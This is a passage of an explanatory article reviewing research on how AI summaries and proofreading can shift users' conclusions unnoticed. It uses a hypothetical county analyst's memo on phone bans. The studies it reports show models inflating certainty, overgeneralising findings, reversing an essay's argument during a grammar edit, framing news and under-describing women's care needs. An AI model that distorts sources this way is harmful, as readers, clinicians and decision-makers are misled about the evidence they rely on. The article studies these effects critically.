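# Hidden influence of AI assistants used only for research summaries and proofreading

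## How could a summary or a proofread change someone's conclusion?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in their training data. Some people let an assistant draft whole documents. Others use it only to find and summarize sources and to correct the grammar, spelling and wording of their own drafts. Mechanical use here means this narrower use, in which the user doesn't ask for opinions or arguments. Proofreading includes copy-editing that leaves the claims unchanged.

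People who use an assistant only for research summaries and proofreading generally assume their conclusions are their own, because they did not ask for its view. Hidden influence is the possibility that the assistant changed a person's conclusion without the person recognising it. This requires no false statement or attempt to persuade. The assistant makes choices when it finds sources, condenses them and corrects drafts, and a user who sees only the result has little basis for judging those choices.

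### How common these uses are

Much ordinary chatbot use is summarising, proofreading or something close to it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing is the most common work task people bring to ChatGPT. The HBS AI Institute's digest of the study, *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, reports that writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and that in about two-thirds of those the user wanted existing text edited, critiqued or summarised. UNU's digest, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the same two-thirds for all writing messages, not just work-related ones, and includes translation. Either way, the figure overstates proofreading, because it also counts requests to critique an argument, which go beyond mechanical correction.

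The most detailed numbers are for researchers. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 of them in March 2026, and nearly half said they frequently used AI to gather information and to edit. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports a share of about 48% among people with under three years' experience and about 34% among those with twenty years or more. Use varies more by discipline. In an Oxford University Press survey covered in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 36% of social scientists frequently used AI tools in their research, as did 35% of those in science, technology and medicine, but only 18% in the arts and humanities, where another 35% never used them.

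Elsevier, a third publisher, found that 58% of researchers had used AI for work by 2025. Evans (2026), in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*, adds that 61% use it to find and summarise new studies and 51% for literature reviews. Those two figures are presumably percentages of AI users, not of the whole sample, because 61% is more than the 58% who had used AI for work at all.

Logs of actual use don't rely on memory, as surveys do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages; 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the split as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. But 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, points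 out that the participants were already interested in AI and that software sorted the messages without any human check.

The figures also depend on the question asked. When Springer Nature asked 3,804 researchers how they typically discover research content, only 23% chose AI tools, and specialist web search came first, according to *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025). More importantly, all these figures measure how common each task is, not how many people use AI only for mechanical tasks. That group may be a good deal smaller, since 68% of the scientists in the ChatGPT study also used it to explore or refine research ideas. The closest evidence on exclusive use is a count of acknowledgements in academic papers, cited in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), where 80% of the thanks to ChatGPT were for text editing and proofreading,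 but authors choose what to acknowledge, and proofreading is the easiest use to admit.

### One memo, from search to final draft

Imagine an analyst in a county education department who has a week to write a memo on whether schools should ban phones. She has no firm view. She will use an assistant to find studies, summarise them and correct her draft, and she will do the thinking herself. (The studies and sentences in her story are invented.)

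The analyst types her question in plain English, and the assistant returns eight studies. She can't judge the studies it left out, and which ones appear is partly a matter of luck. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely accessible tools in sixteen audit runs and found that plain-language requests often produced lists with little overlap with a librarian's. More formal search terms helped, but repeated runs still returned different sets. Gaps can also be systematic. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a test of AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern, advises researchers to check whether some publishers' journals, or older articles, are missing. If the search misses older journals or paywalled articles, and these include the studies that found no benefit from phone bans, the analyst's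 evidence will favor bans before she starts reading.

Next she asks for summaries. One of the eight studies covered fourteen schools in poor districts. After a ban, test scores rose slightly among the weakest fifth of pupils and stayed flat among everyone else, and the researchers wrote that the ban "may have contributed". The assistant's summary reads: "Phone bans raise test scores, particularly for struggling pupils." Poor districts have dropped out, so a finding about fourteen schools now covers schools in general. This is overgeneralisation, the statement of a finding more broadly than the study supports. "May have contributed" has become "raise", which is a certainty distortion: the restatement sounds surer than its source. (The error can run the other way too, when a firm finding comes back wrapped in hedges.)

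A summary can favor one side without any such error. "Scores rose among the weakest fifth of pupils" and "scores did not change for four pupils in five" both accurately describe the same result. This is framing, which means presenting the same facts with different emphasis, order or tone. A reader who sees only the first description will probably think better of bans than one who sees only the second.

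The order in which she reads the sources also matters, because a first figure or answer pulls later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. If the first summary puts the benefit at two extra months of learning and she then reads a study that found no benefit, she may settle on one month. A colleague who read the same studies in reverse might settle on a week.

By now she has formed a cautious view, and she writes, "The evidence suggests that a ban might help some pupils." She asks the assistant to fix the grammar, and it returns "The evidence shows that a ban will help pupils." The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it also replaces "suggests" with "shows" and "might" with "will", and drops "some". If she is tired and the memo is long, she accepts every change.

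*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which a model was told to correct the grammar of a student essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. The model reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and removed "perhaps". It had also received an expert's feedback on the essay, so this was not exactly the simple proofread that the analyst asked for.

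The analyst reads the summaries while she is still making up her mind, so they can change what she thinks. The proofread comes after she has decided. It most directly affects what she signs, and so what the county councillors read, even if her opinion never changes.

### Leans that nobody requested

Nobody told the analyst's assistant to favour phone bans, so any lean in its output would be latent bias, which comes from the model's training rather than from a request in the prompt. A possible example appears in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), where the model Gemma produced its own versions of people's posts about feminism, and most were more favourable to feminism than the originals. Prompted bias is a lean that an experimenter, company or user tells the model to show, as when a software firm tells its assistant to speak well of the firm's products.

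Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent from prompted bias in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, and note that most research on AI persuasion has dealt with the prompted kind. This limits what that research can tell us about mechanical use. If a model instructed to push one side changes people's opinions, the experiment shows that such text can persuade, but not whether the default product an analyst uses leans far enough to affect her.

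### Leans compared with what?

A summary has to leave things out to be useful, so an omission is not in itself a sign of influence. A 300-word summary of a 9,000-word paper drops some 97% of the words, and human abstracts, press releases and colleagues' notes are selective too. The analyst would have reason to worry if the omissions consistently favoured one conclusion. Suppose eight summaries each lose a caveat. If some of those caveats favoured a ban and others counted against it, her picture of the evidence is less precise, but if all eight counted against a ban, the ban looks better to her than it would have with the caveats included.

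Whether a summary counts as slanted also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the source shows where it is unfaithful, and that is the right test for anyone who would otherwise have read the whole paper. Few people with eight papers to cover in a week would do that. For them, a fairer comparison may be with a summary written by a person, which could be just as lopsided, or with no summary at all, in which case the analyst would have relied on the title, the abstract or what she already believed. An assistant's summary could be unfaithful to the source and still leave her better informed than the realistic alternative would.

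Shu and colleagues had participants read about two events in American history, either on Wikipedia, which served as a human-written baseline, or in summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Those who read the model's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers afterwards than those who read Wikipedia. This doesn't show which text is closer to a neutral account, or whether a neutral account of a general strike exists.

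### Four claims that need different evidence

Discussions of AI influence often run together four things that could have happened to the analyst.

1. The text changed. A summary differs in meaning from its study, or the corrected draft from the original. Anyone with both documents and some patience can establish this, although doing it for thousands of documents requires a measure that tracks meaning and ignores mere rewording.

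2. The reader's view changed. The analyst now thinks better of phone bans than she would have done without the assistant. No inspection of documents can establish this. It takes people who read the assistant's version, comparable people who read something else, and the same questions to both groups. The difference between their answers is the attitude shift.

3. The published conclusion changed. She recommends a ban across the county where she would otherwise have recommended a trial in a few schools. The evidence here is finished work: memos from people with the assistant and from people without it, scored for the position they take.

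4. The person did not notice. Researchers have to ask her whether she saw a lean or an altered claim, and what she believes shaped her conclusion, and then set her answers against an effect they have measured separately.

Hidden influence in the full sense needs a changed conclusion together with the failure to notice.

A changed text may not change the analyst's view, though people take this step for granted more often than any other. She may open the original study and see the difference. She may discount confident prose because she knows where it came from. She may have believed the overstated claim already, or the distortion may concern a detail that has no bearing on phone bans. The reversed comparison in the essay on self-driving cars is good evidence that the text changed, but it doesn't show whether anyone's view did. The students wrote those essays in 2021 and the researchers ran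 them through the models years later, so no student had the chance to accept or reject an edit.

The GPT-4o summaries that changed opinions were factually accurate, so a fact-checker who found no errors in them would have been wrong to conclude that they had no effect.

The analyst's published conclusion can also differ from her view. She may sign a memo firmer than her opinion because she skimmed the corrections, or she may privately become more favorable to a ban while her department's standing policy keeps the recommendation unchanged. Usage logs offer only a hint about whether people notice the assistant's influence. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on the assistant's output, by asking for clarification, a check or a revision, after about one-third of requests. After the rest, they may have checked the answer elsewhere, seen nothing to query, or not looked.

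### Randomised comparisons and effect sizes

Testing whether an assistant changed someone's view or conclusion is hard because people who choose to use one differ from people who do not, perhaps in age, haste or confidence, and those differences could explain a gap in their opinions. Randomly assigning who has access to an assistant removes this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 45 to write without an AI model and 55 to have the option of using one.

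Random assignment protects only the comparison between the groups it created. In that experiment, it determined who had access to the model, but the 55 people with access chose how much to use it, and 28 of them used it lightly or not at all to generate text. Comparing the heavy users with the group that had no access is therefore less reliable, because people who have the model write most of an essay may have held weaker views on money and happiness to begin with.

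Once researchers have two comparable groups, they need a way to express how far apart the groups are. Opinion scales vary from study to study, so they commonly report Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Shu and colleagues scored opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The difference of 0.10 corresponds to an effect size (d) of 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small.

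A d of 0.14 means the two groups overlap almost completely. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summaries would give a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. An effect that small would be undetectable in any one analyst, who could truthfully report that she did not feel influenced. It could still add up across everyone who reads summaries from the same model, provided the lean is in the same direction across topics and readers do not get an opposite lean from somewhere else.

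## Do AI summaries say what their sources say?

The analyst's hypothetical summary left out the poor districts and changed "may have contributed" to "raise". Researchers often find both kinds of error when they test real models. The rate depends on the model, the prompt and, most of all, what the researchers count. Many of the tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the errors.

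### From one sample to everyone

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The rest covered 100 full medical articles. Two coders read each text and marked whether it stated its results broadly, either as a "generic" claim about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or "75%", in the present tense, or as a recommendation.

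| Change | Original abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limited claim to generic | A diabetes drug "was superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes | The drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
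| Description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in heart patients | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

The change of tense broadens the claim. "Coffee did not cause extra heartbeats" describes what happened to the people in one trial, while "coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" is a claim about coffee drinkers in general, including people unlike anyone in the trial. Some summaries changed more than the tense. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's version, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The association might exist partly because healthier women find those choices easier, but "lowers" means that the choices themselves reduce the risk.

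In the headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. That range covers three prompts and only the 100 medical abstracts. Each figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of abstracts with one. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. With a plain request for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, an excess of 45 percentage points. The excess was 69 points for Llama 3.3 and 26 for DeepSeek. It was 11 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither model differed significantly from the abstracts in the main analysis. Summaries rarely narrowed a broad claim, doing so in 2% to 5% of cases for the newer models.

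The general science abstracts may be closer to what the analyst reads. Of those 100 abstracts, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, so the models had few chances to add one. If education research is similar, some of the overreach in her summaries would come from the researchers rather than the assistant.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that specialists wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly broader than the articles, while the specialists' summaries were not. The odds ratio between the AI summaries and the specialists' was 4.85. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that ratio would imply about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is just over twice the specialists' share, not five times. The comparison did not include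 Claude or press officers, who have more reason to hype a finding than specialists writing for other specialists.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the test shows models loosening the careful wording of abstracts, which is different from exaggerating the evidence. On this view, the result may reflect a difference in genre, and whether it matters depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of the point, since they did not judge whether any particular broad claim was justified and accept that many are. Still, someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the finding.

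Readers seem to take the looser wording as a broader claim. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people and two chatbots research conclusions in different wordings. On average, the respondents judged that the bare present-tense version applied to more people than the past-tense or hedged versions. Laypeople also read the bare version more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. So a scientist may write "statins reduce the risk" meaning it narrowly, and a layperson who reads the same words in a summary may take them more broadly.

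In that study, Peters and colleagues also asked people and newer models to choose the best of four wordings for reporting a statistically significant, medium-sized result. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified wording ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. Choosing a wording is not the same task as summarising, so the result suggests only that ChatGPT-5 still tends to favour broad claims.

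Very short summaries can also lose specifics. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared extremely short summaries of scientific papers written by models and by people. Those from most models contained fewer named entities, such as places and organisations, for their length than the human-written ones. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was the exception.

### How "may" becomes "is"

A summary can keep the right population and still get the certainty wrong. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens when a model restates a text. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift for one pair of texts is then

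δ = c(restatement) − c(source)

The certainty distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues split it into upward and downward shifts. A rate of 50% means that half the restatements changed the certainty, but the rate doesn't measure how large the changes were.

The researchers could not measure c(x) directly, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people. They had the judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. They then repeated the comparison with the order reversed and counted contradictory verdicts as no change.

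Their opening example is a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had seen increased empty space behind the patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD, presenting the radiologist's guess as a finding. A doctor reading the paraphrase might start treating COPD without considering the other causes that the original left open. A check for invented facts could easily miss the problem, because the report mentions both the space and the disease.

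Other shifts in the data are milder. "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which drops both "appears" and the hint that the heart was at the upper end of normal. The judge also counted the change from "may be more important" to "can matter more" as a rise in certainty, though many readers would not notice it. The rates below therefore mix dangerous changes with nearly harmless ones.

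| What five models did | Share with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% of sentences |
| Rewrote a scientific finding for a newspaper | 44.3–75.3% of sentences |
| Paraphrased a radiology finding | 24.3–38.3% of sentences |
| Simplified a radiology finding | 12.5–26.8% of sentences |
| Paraphrased or summarised an academic abstract | 15.0–24.8% of matched claims |

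In the single-sentence tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, gpt-5.4-nano (a small model) and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. Tentative sentences have more room to move up than down, which explains at most part of the imbalance. Among scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the firmest.

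The highest figures are weak evidence about mechanical use. The newspaper task asked for summaries in the style of *The New York Times*, which the analyst would not request for her sources. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace "may" and "suggests" along with the rest of the wording.

The academic abstracts are a better match, because one of the tasks was to condense each abstract into a sentence for a literature review. The rate was lower there, but the imbalance was much stronger, with upward shifts about 3 to 11 times as common as downward ones, depending on the model. If an assistant strengthened one claim in five across the analyst's eight summaries, the evidence as a whole would look firmer to her than it is, and reading more summaries from the same assistant would not correct that.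 The result for abstracts is also the less secure one, because Belem and colleagues checked their single-sentence judge against human raters but did only a limited check of the version for whole documents.

When findings were paraphrased repeatedly, the shift in certainty kept growing for radiology, but for scientific findings most of it came in the first paraphrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed. This matters when people give an AI text that an AI has already written, for instance if a colleague asks an assistant to summarise the analyst's summaries.

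The problem persisted in larger models. In the newspaper task, the rate was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's full-sized gpt-5.4 had about the same rate as gpt-5.4-nano (46% and 44%), although fewer of the full-sized model's changes were upward.

People disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Among the 129 raters in the validation study, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The LLM judge tracked the average human verdict better than a typical individual rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. This supports using the judge for averages over hundreds of pairs, but gives only weak support for trusting its verdict on any one sentence. It also raises false alarms. In an early trial on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, the judge reported a shift in 13, nine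 of them toward greater certainty.

Belem and colleagues also ran the judge on human-written news reports of the same scientific findings and got a distortion rate of 23.9%, about half the rate of the best model in the newspaper task. Because the same judge scored both, its errors affect both rates. The comparison is not controlled, since the journalists had their own context and goals. Human reporting is also an imperfect standard. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Petroc Sumner and colleagues on press releases and health news, which suggests that media coverage inflates around 30% of scientific findings.

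### Lost doubt in hospital notes

Doctors use words like "possible" to tell each other what still needs testing. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep such words when they summarise hospital documents for another clinician or rewrite them for a patient. They used a list of about 90 stock phrases, such as "likely" and "cannot exclude", to label how sure the writer was about each finding in 1,200 documents.

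With a basic prompt, three models left out about half or more of the findings, though a summary is meant to leave some things out. Among the findings they kept, the models preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46%. They turned another 38% to 45% into definite statements, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They added caution to only 1% to 2%.

These rates look far worse than those of Belem and colleagues, who found that certainty changed in 2% to 5% of the matched sentences when models reworded whole radiology findings. Both teams tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model can't explain the gap, but their tasks and measures differed. Du and colleagues relied on a list of fixed phrases, so they may have counted an equally cautious rewording as a loss if it wasn't on the list. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds found 82% of a sample of the labels correct.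 About a third of the labels marked firm statements that a condition was absent, such as "no evidence of", rather than doubts. In both studies, certainty usually rose when it changed, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often a given hospital summary will go wrong.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, the informal signs of hesitation in speech, while formal hedges became slightly more common. An assistant's summary of an interview or meeting may therefore leave out signs of doubt, and counting words like "may" would not reveal the loss.

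### What a summary puts first

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for framing in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles. One article reported a study that found South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported only that finding. One system's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries may be compatible with the facts, but the system's summary presents them as a scandal, which can shape how readers feel about them, before it states any.

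Pastorino and Moosavi counted a summary as framed if it interpreted the article in an identifiable way, such as through loaded wording, selective emphasis or assignment of blame. Three OpenAI models voted on each summary, and the researchers adjusted the totals using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled. Among human summaries, 31% of those on health and science and about 53% of those on politics were framed. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both figures. Systems with extra training on the BBC's own summaries produced framed summaries less often than their base versions, which suggests that developers can reduce framing through training.

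These models are old by current standards. More importantly for the question of hidden influence, the yes-or-no measure doesn't record which way a summary leans, so a model that made every story more dramatic would score badly without favouring any side. Some of the framing may also have come from the articles themselves.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, measured the direction of bias in AI summaries. He took care records for 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. The two versions otherwise matched, so a consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarising model. This method avoids deciding what a neutral summary would look like, which is hard for a news story or a general strike.

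Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma did, usually by making men's needs more prominent. Gemma described one man as having a "complex medical history" and a woman with the same conditions as having only "a medical history". It described another man as having received hospital treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but his female counterpart as having "health complications". Across all the summaries, Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men.

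Gemma had mostly left out or blurred the women's conditions. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across every summary, about 1.6 million chances for a model to make something up, and found only 18 invented terms, so invention did not cause the difference. A social worker who checked a woman's summary against her file could find every statement true, and would need the man's version to see the pattern. Rickman argues that such summaries could affect who receives care, though he did not test this on care staff. Both were small models from 2024, and the contrast between them is a reason not to assume that all assistants share the same bias.

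### Why summaries drift

The most popular explanation is training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it using people's ratings of its answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers, so models learn to produce them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models word risks, cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work that found a preference for confident wording after this stage of training. That work tested models answering questions from memory, though, so it may not apply to models summarizing a source they have been given.

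Models may also copy the habits of a genre. In the newspaper task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's "We find" and distorted less. Genre can't fully explain the increase in certainty, because certainty also rose in plain paraphrases. Length can't fully explain it either. Shorter texts have less room for hedges, but Belem and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for length.

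They also asked the models about each scientific claim separately, to test whether a model strengthens claims that its own answers support and weakens claims that they cast doubt on. They found no meaningful relationship between the answers and the shifts. This is mildly reassuring for the analyst. If it holds for current assistants, the strengthening of her summaries would not depend on whether the model's own answers favoured phone bans. The strengthening could still tilt her memo if most of the studies she found favoured the same side.

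Misunderstanding hedges doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. But when it summarised or rewrote documents with a basic prompt, it preserved the level of certainty in fewer than half of the findings it kept. If a model can recognise a hedge but drops it anyway, a better instruction might help.

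### Which instructions help

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee did this, the odds of a broad conclusion were 90% higher than with a plain request. DeepSeek's summaries went from drawing broad conclusions 26 points more often than the medical abstracts to 67 points more often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap fell from 11 points to 4. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they tested only one such wording.

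More specific requests work better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty. Together these instructions cut the average distortion rate from 51% to 40% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64% to 42% for newspaper versions. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced upward and downward shifts in certainty. That balance helps someone combining eight summaries more than someone relying on one, because any single summary still has a substantial chance of conveying the wrong degree of certainty. Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements hedged, with similar results. The share of retained findings with the right certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points but never exceeded 63%.

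The evidence on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at temperature 0 than at their usual setting. The two studies measured different errors in different models, so both could be right. Many chat apps don't let users change the setting.

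Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make assistants report study results in the past tense by default, as top medical journals commonly do. They did not test this. The past tense might have kept the claim about the coffee trial limited to that trial, but it would not have restored the word "possible" to the X-ray report.

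## Do people who read AI summaries reach different conclusions?

Slanted summaries change readers' conclusions, at least for the few minutes that an experiment usually lasts. It is much less certain how much ordinary summaries do, because researchers have mostly tested summaries that they slanted on purpose or chose because a model had badly misrepresented the source. The best test of ordinary summaries, on American history, found a small shift.

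In the main experiments, participants report what they think, or what they would buy, soon after reading. The results are therefore evidence about whether the analyst's view of phone bans would change, but only weak evidence about what she would recommend in a memo a week later.

### Default history summaries against Wikipedia

Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. After each text, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. Because these questions went beyond the events, a reader's opinions could shift even if they learned every fact correctly.

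Shu and colleagues describe the 0.10-point gap between readers of the default summaries and readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.14) as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the gap, because both averages are about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal".

The estimate is also imprecise. The study had four groups, two of which read deliberately slanted summaries. If the groups were about equal in size, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a d of about 0.27. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect of the default summaries in any of the three. An effect this small could easily go undetected in the subgroups, because smaller samples give noisier estimates. But a further analysis, which compared the evidence for and against an effect, moderately favored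 no effect within the subgroups. The overall shift is probably real, but one large replication could overturn it.

Shu and colleagues tested readers' opinions on only two events, both protests by groups that the American left tends to support. A model that wrote warmly about any protesters would look liberal on both. The researchers partly ruled this out by examining GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, where the framing again tended to be liberal. The liberal framing also persisted when they dropped an instruction telling the model to act as a historian and teacher. This makes a general liberal lean in GPT-4o's historical writing more likely, but they did not test whether the extra summaries changed readers' opinions.

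The 0.10 gap is also relative to Wikipedia, not to a neutral baseline. The analyst would otherwise have skimmed abstracts or asked a colleague, and the gap relative to those alternatives may be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

### Where the 32-point gap comes from

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports a far more dramatic result, that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, opens with the same claim, and Live Science used it as a headline, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

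In one study, seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals, a gap that ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* correctly gives as 32 percentage points. The summary readers were thus about 62% more likely to say they would buy. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

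The gap depends on which summaries the researchers chose. According to the press release, they picked examples with "extreme framing changes". Alessa and colleagues told a peer reviewer that they used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. So one group read that a product was good and the other read that it was mediocre or bad, and the first group was unsurprisingly keener to buy it. The experiment shows that such an error influences readers who can't see the original. It doesn't estimate the effect of an average summary, though the abstract, the press release and the headline all describe it as if it did.

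*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports how often four models changed a review's sentiment in each direction. On Amazon reviews, about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries from three of the models and 21% from the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3. If 4 summaries in 100 raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made good reviews sound duller could lower that average.

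The result is also probably less certain than the statistical test implies. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference. When two groups are compared on a yes-or-no question, this value can't exceed the number of answers, so the study's 70 participants must have given more than one answer each. A standard chi-squared test assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. The 32-point gap is large enough that it would most likely survive a test that accounts for this.

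### What counted as a change of sentiment

In a separate audit of texts, Alessa and colleagues measured how often summaries changed the tone of their source. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the tone counted as changed if the two labels differed. The first version of the study reported changes in 22% of cases. The published version reports 26%, after the researchers added two newer models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which changed the label more often than most of the original four. All of these models are small or old by current standards.

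Some of the changes may be errors by the judge, which agreed with customers' star ratings on 92% of a test set of reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs even if nothing had changed. That is roughly the rate it reported for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models on Amazon reviews. The mistakes are probably related, because a summary of an ambiguous review is often ambiguous in the same way, so the actual rate of false reports should be lower, but the audit can't support a precise figure.

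Other changes may be improvements. The first version of the study includes a review of a Samsung tablet that begins with praise ("fun, useful tablet for the price"), complains about storage and connection problems, and ends with the customer returning it. The judge labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative, so the pair counted as a change of framing. But the summary mentions the praise, the faults and the return, so a shopper who read only the summary would have understood the customer's verdict.

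One peer reviewer raised this problem in general terms, arguing that a shift in emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgement and that the audit had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the customer's sentiment, and that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers would be impractical. The second point is fair for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether reading AI summaries makes them worse informed than they would otherwise be.

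### One-sided summaries with both sides in view

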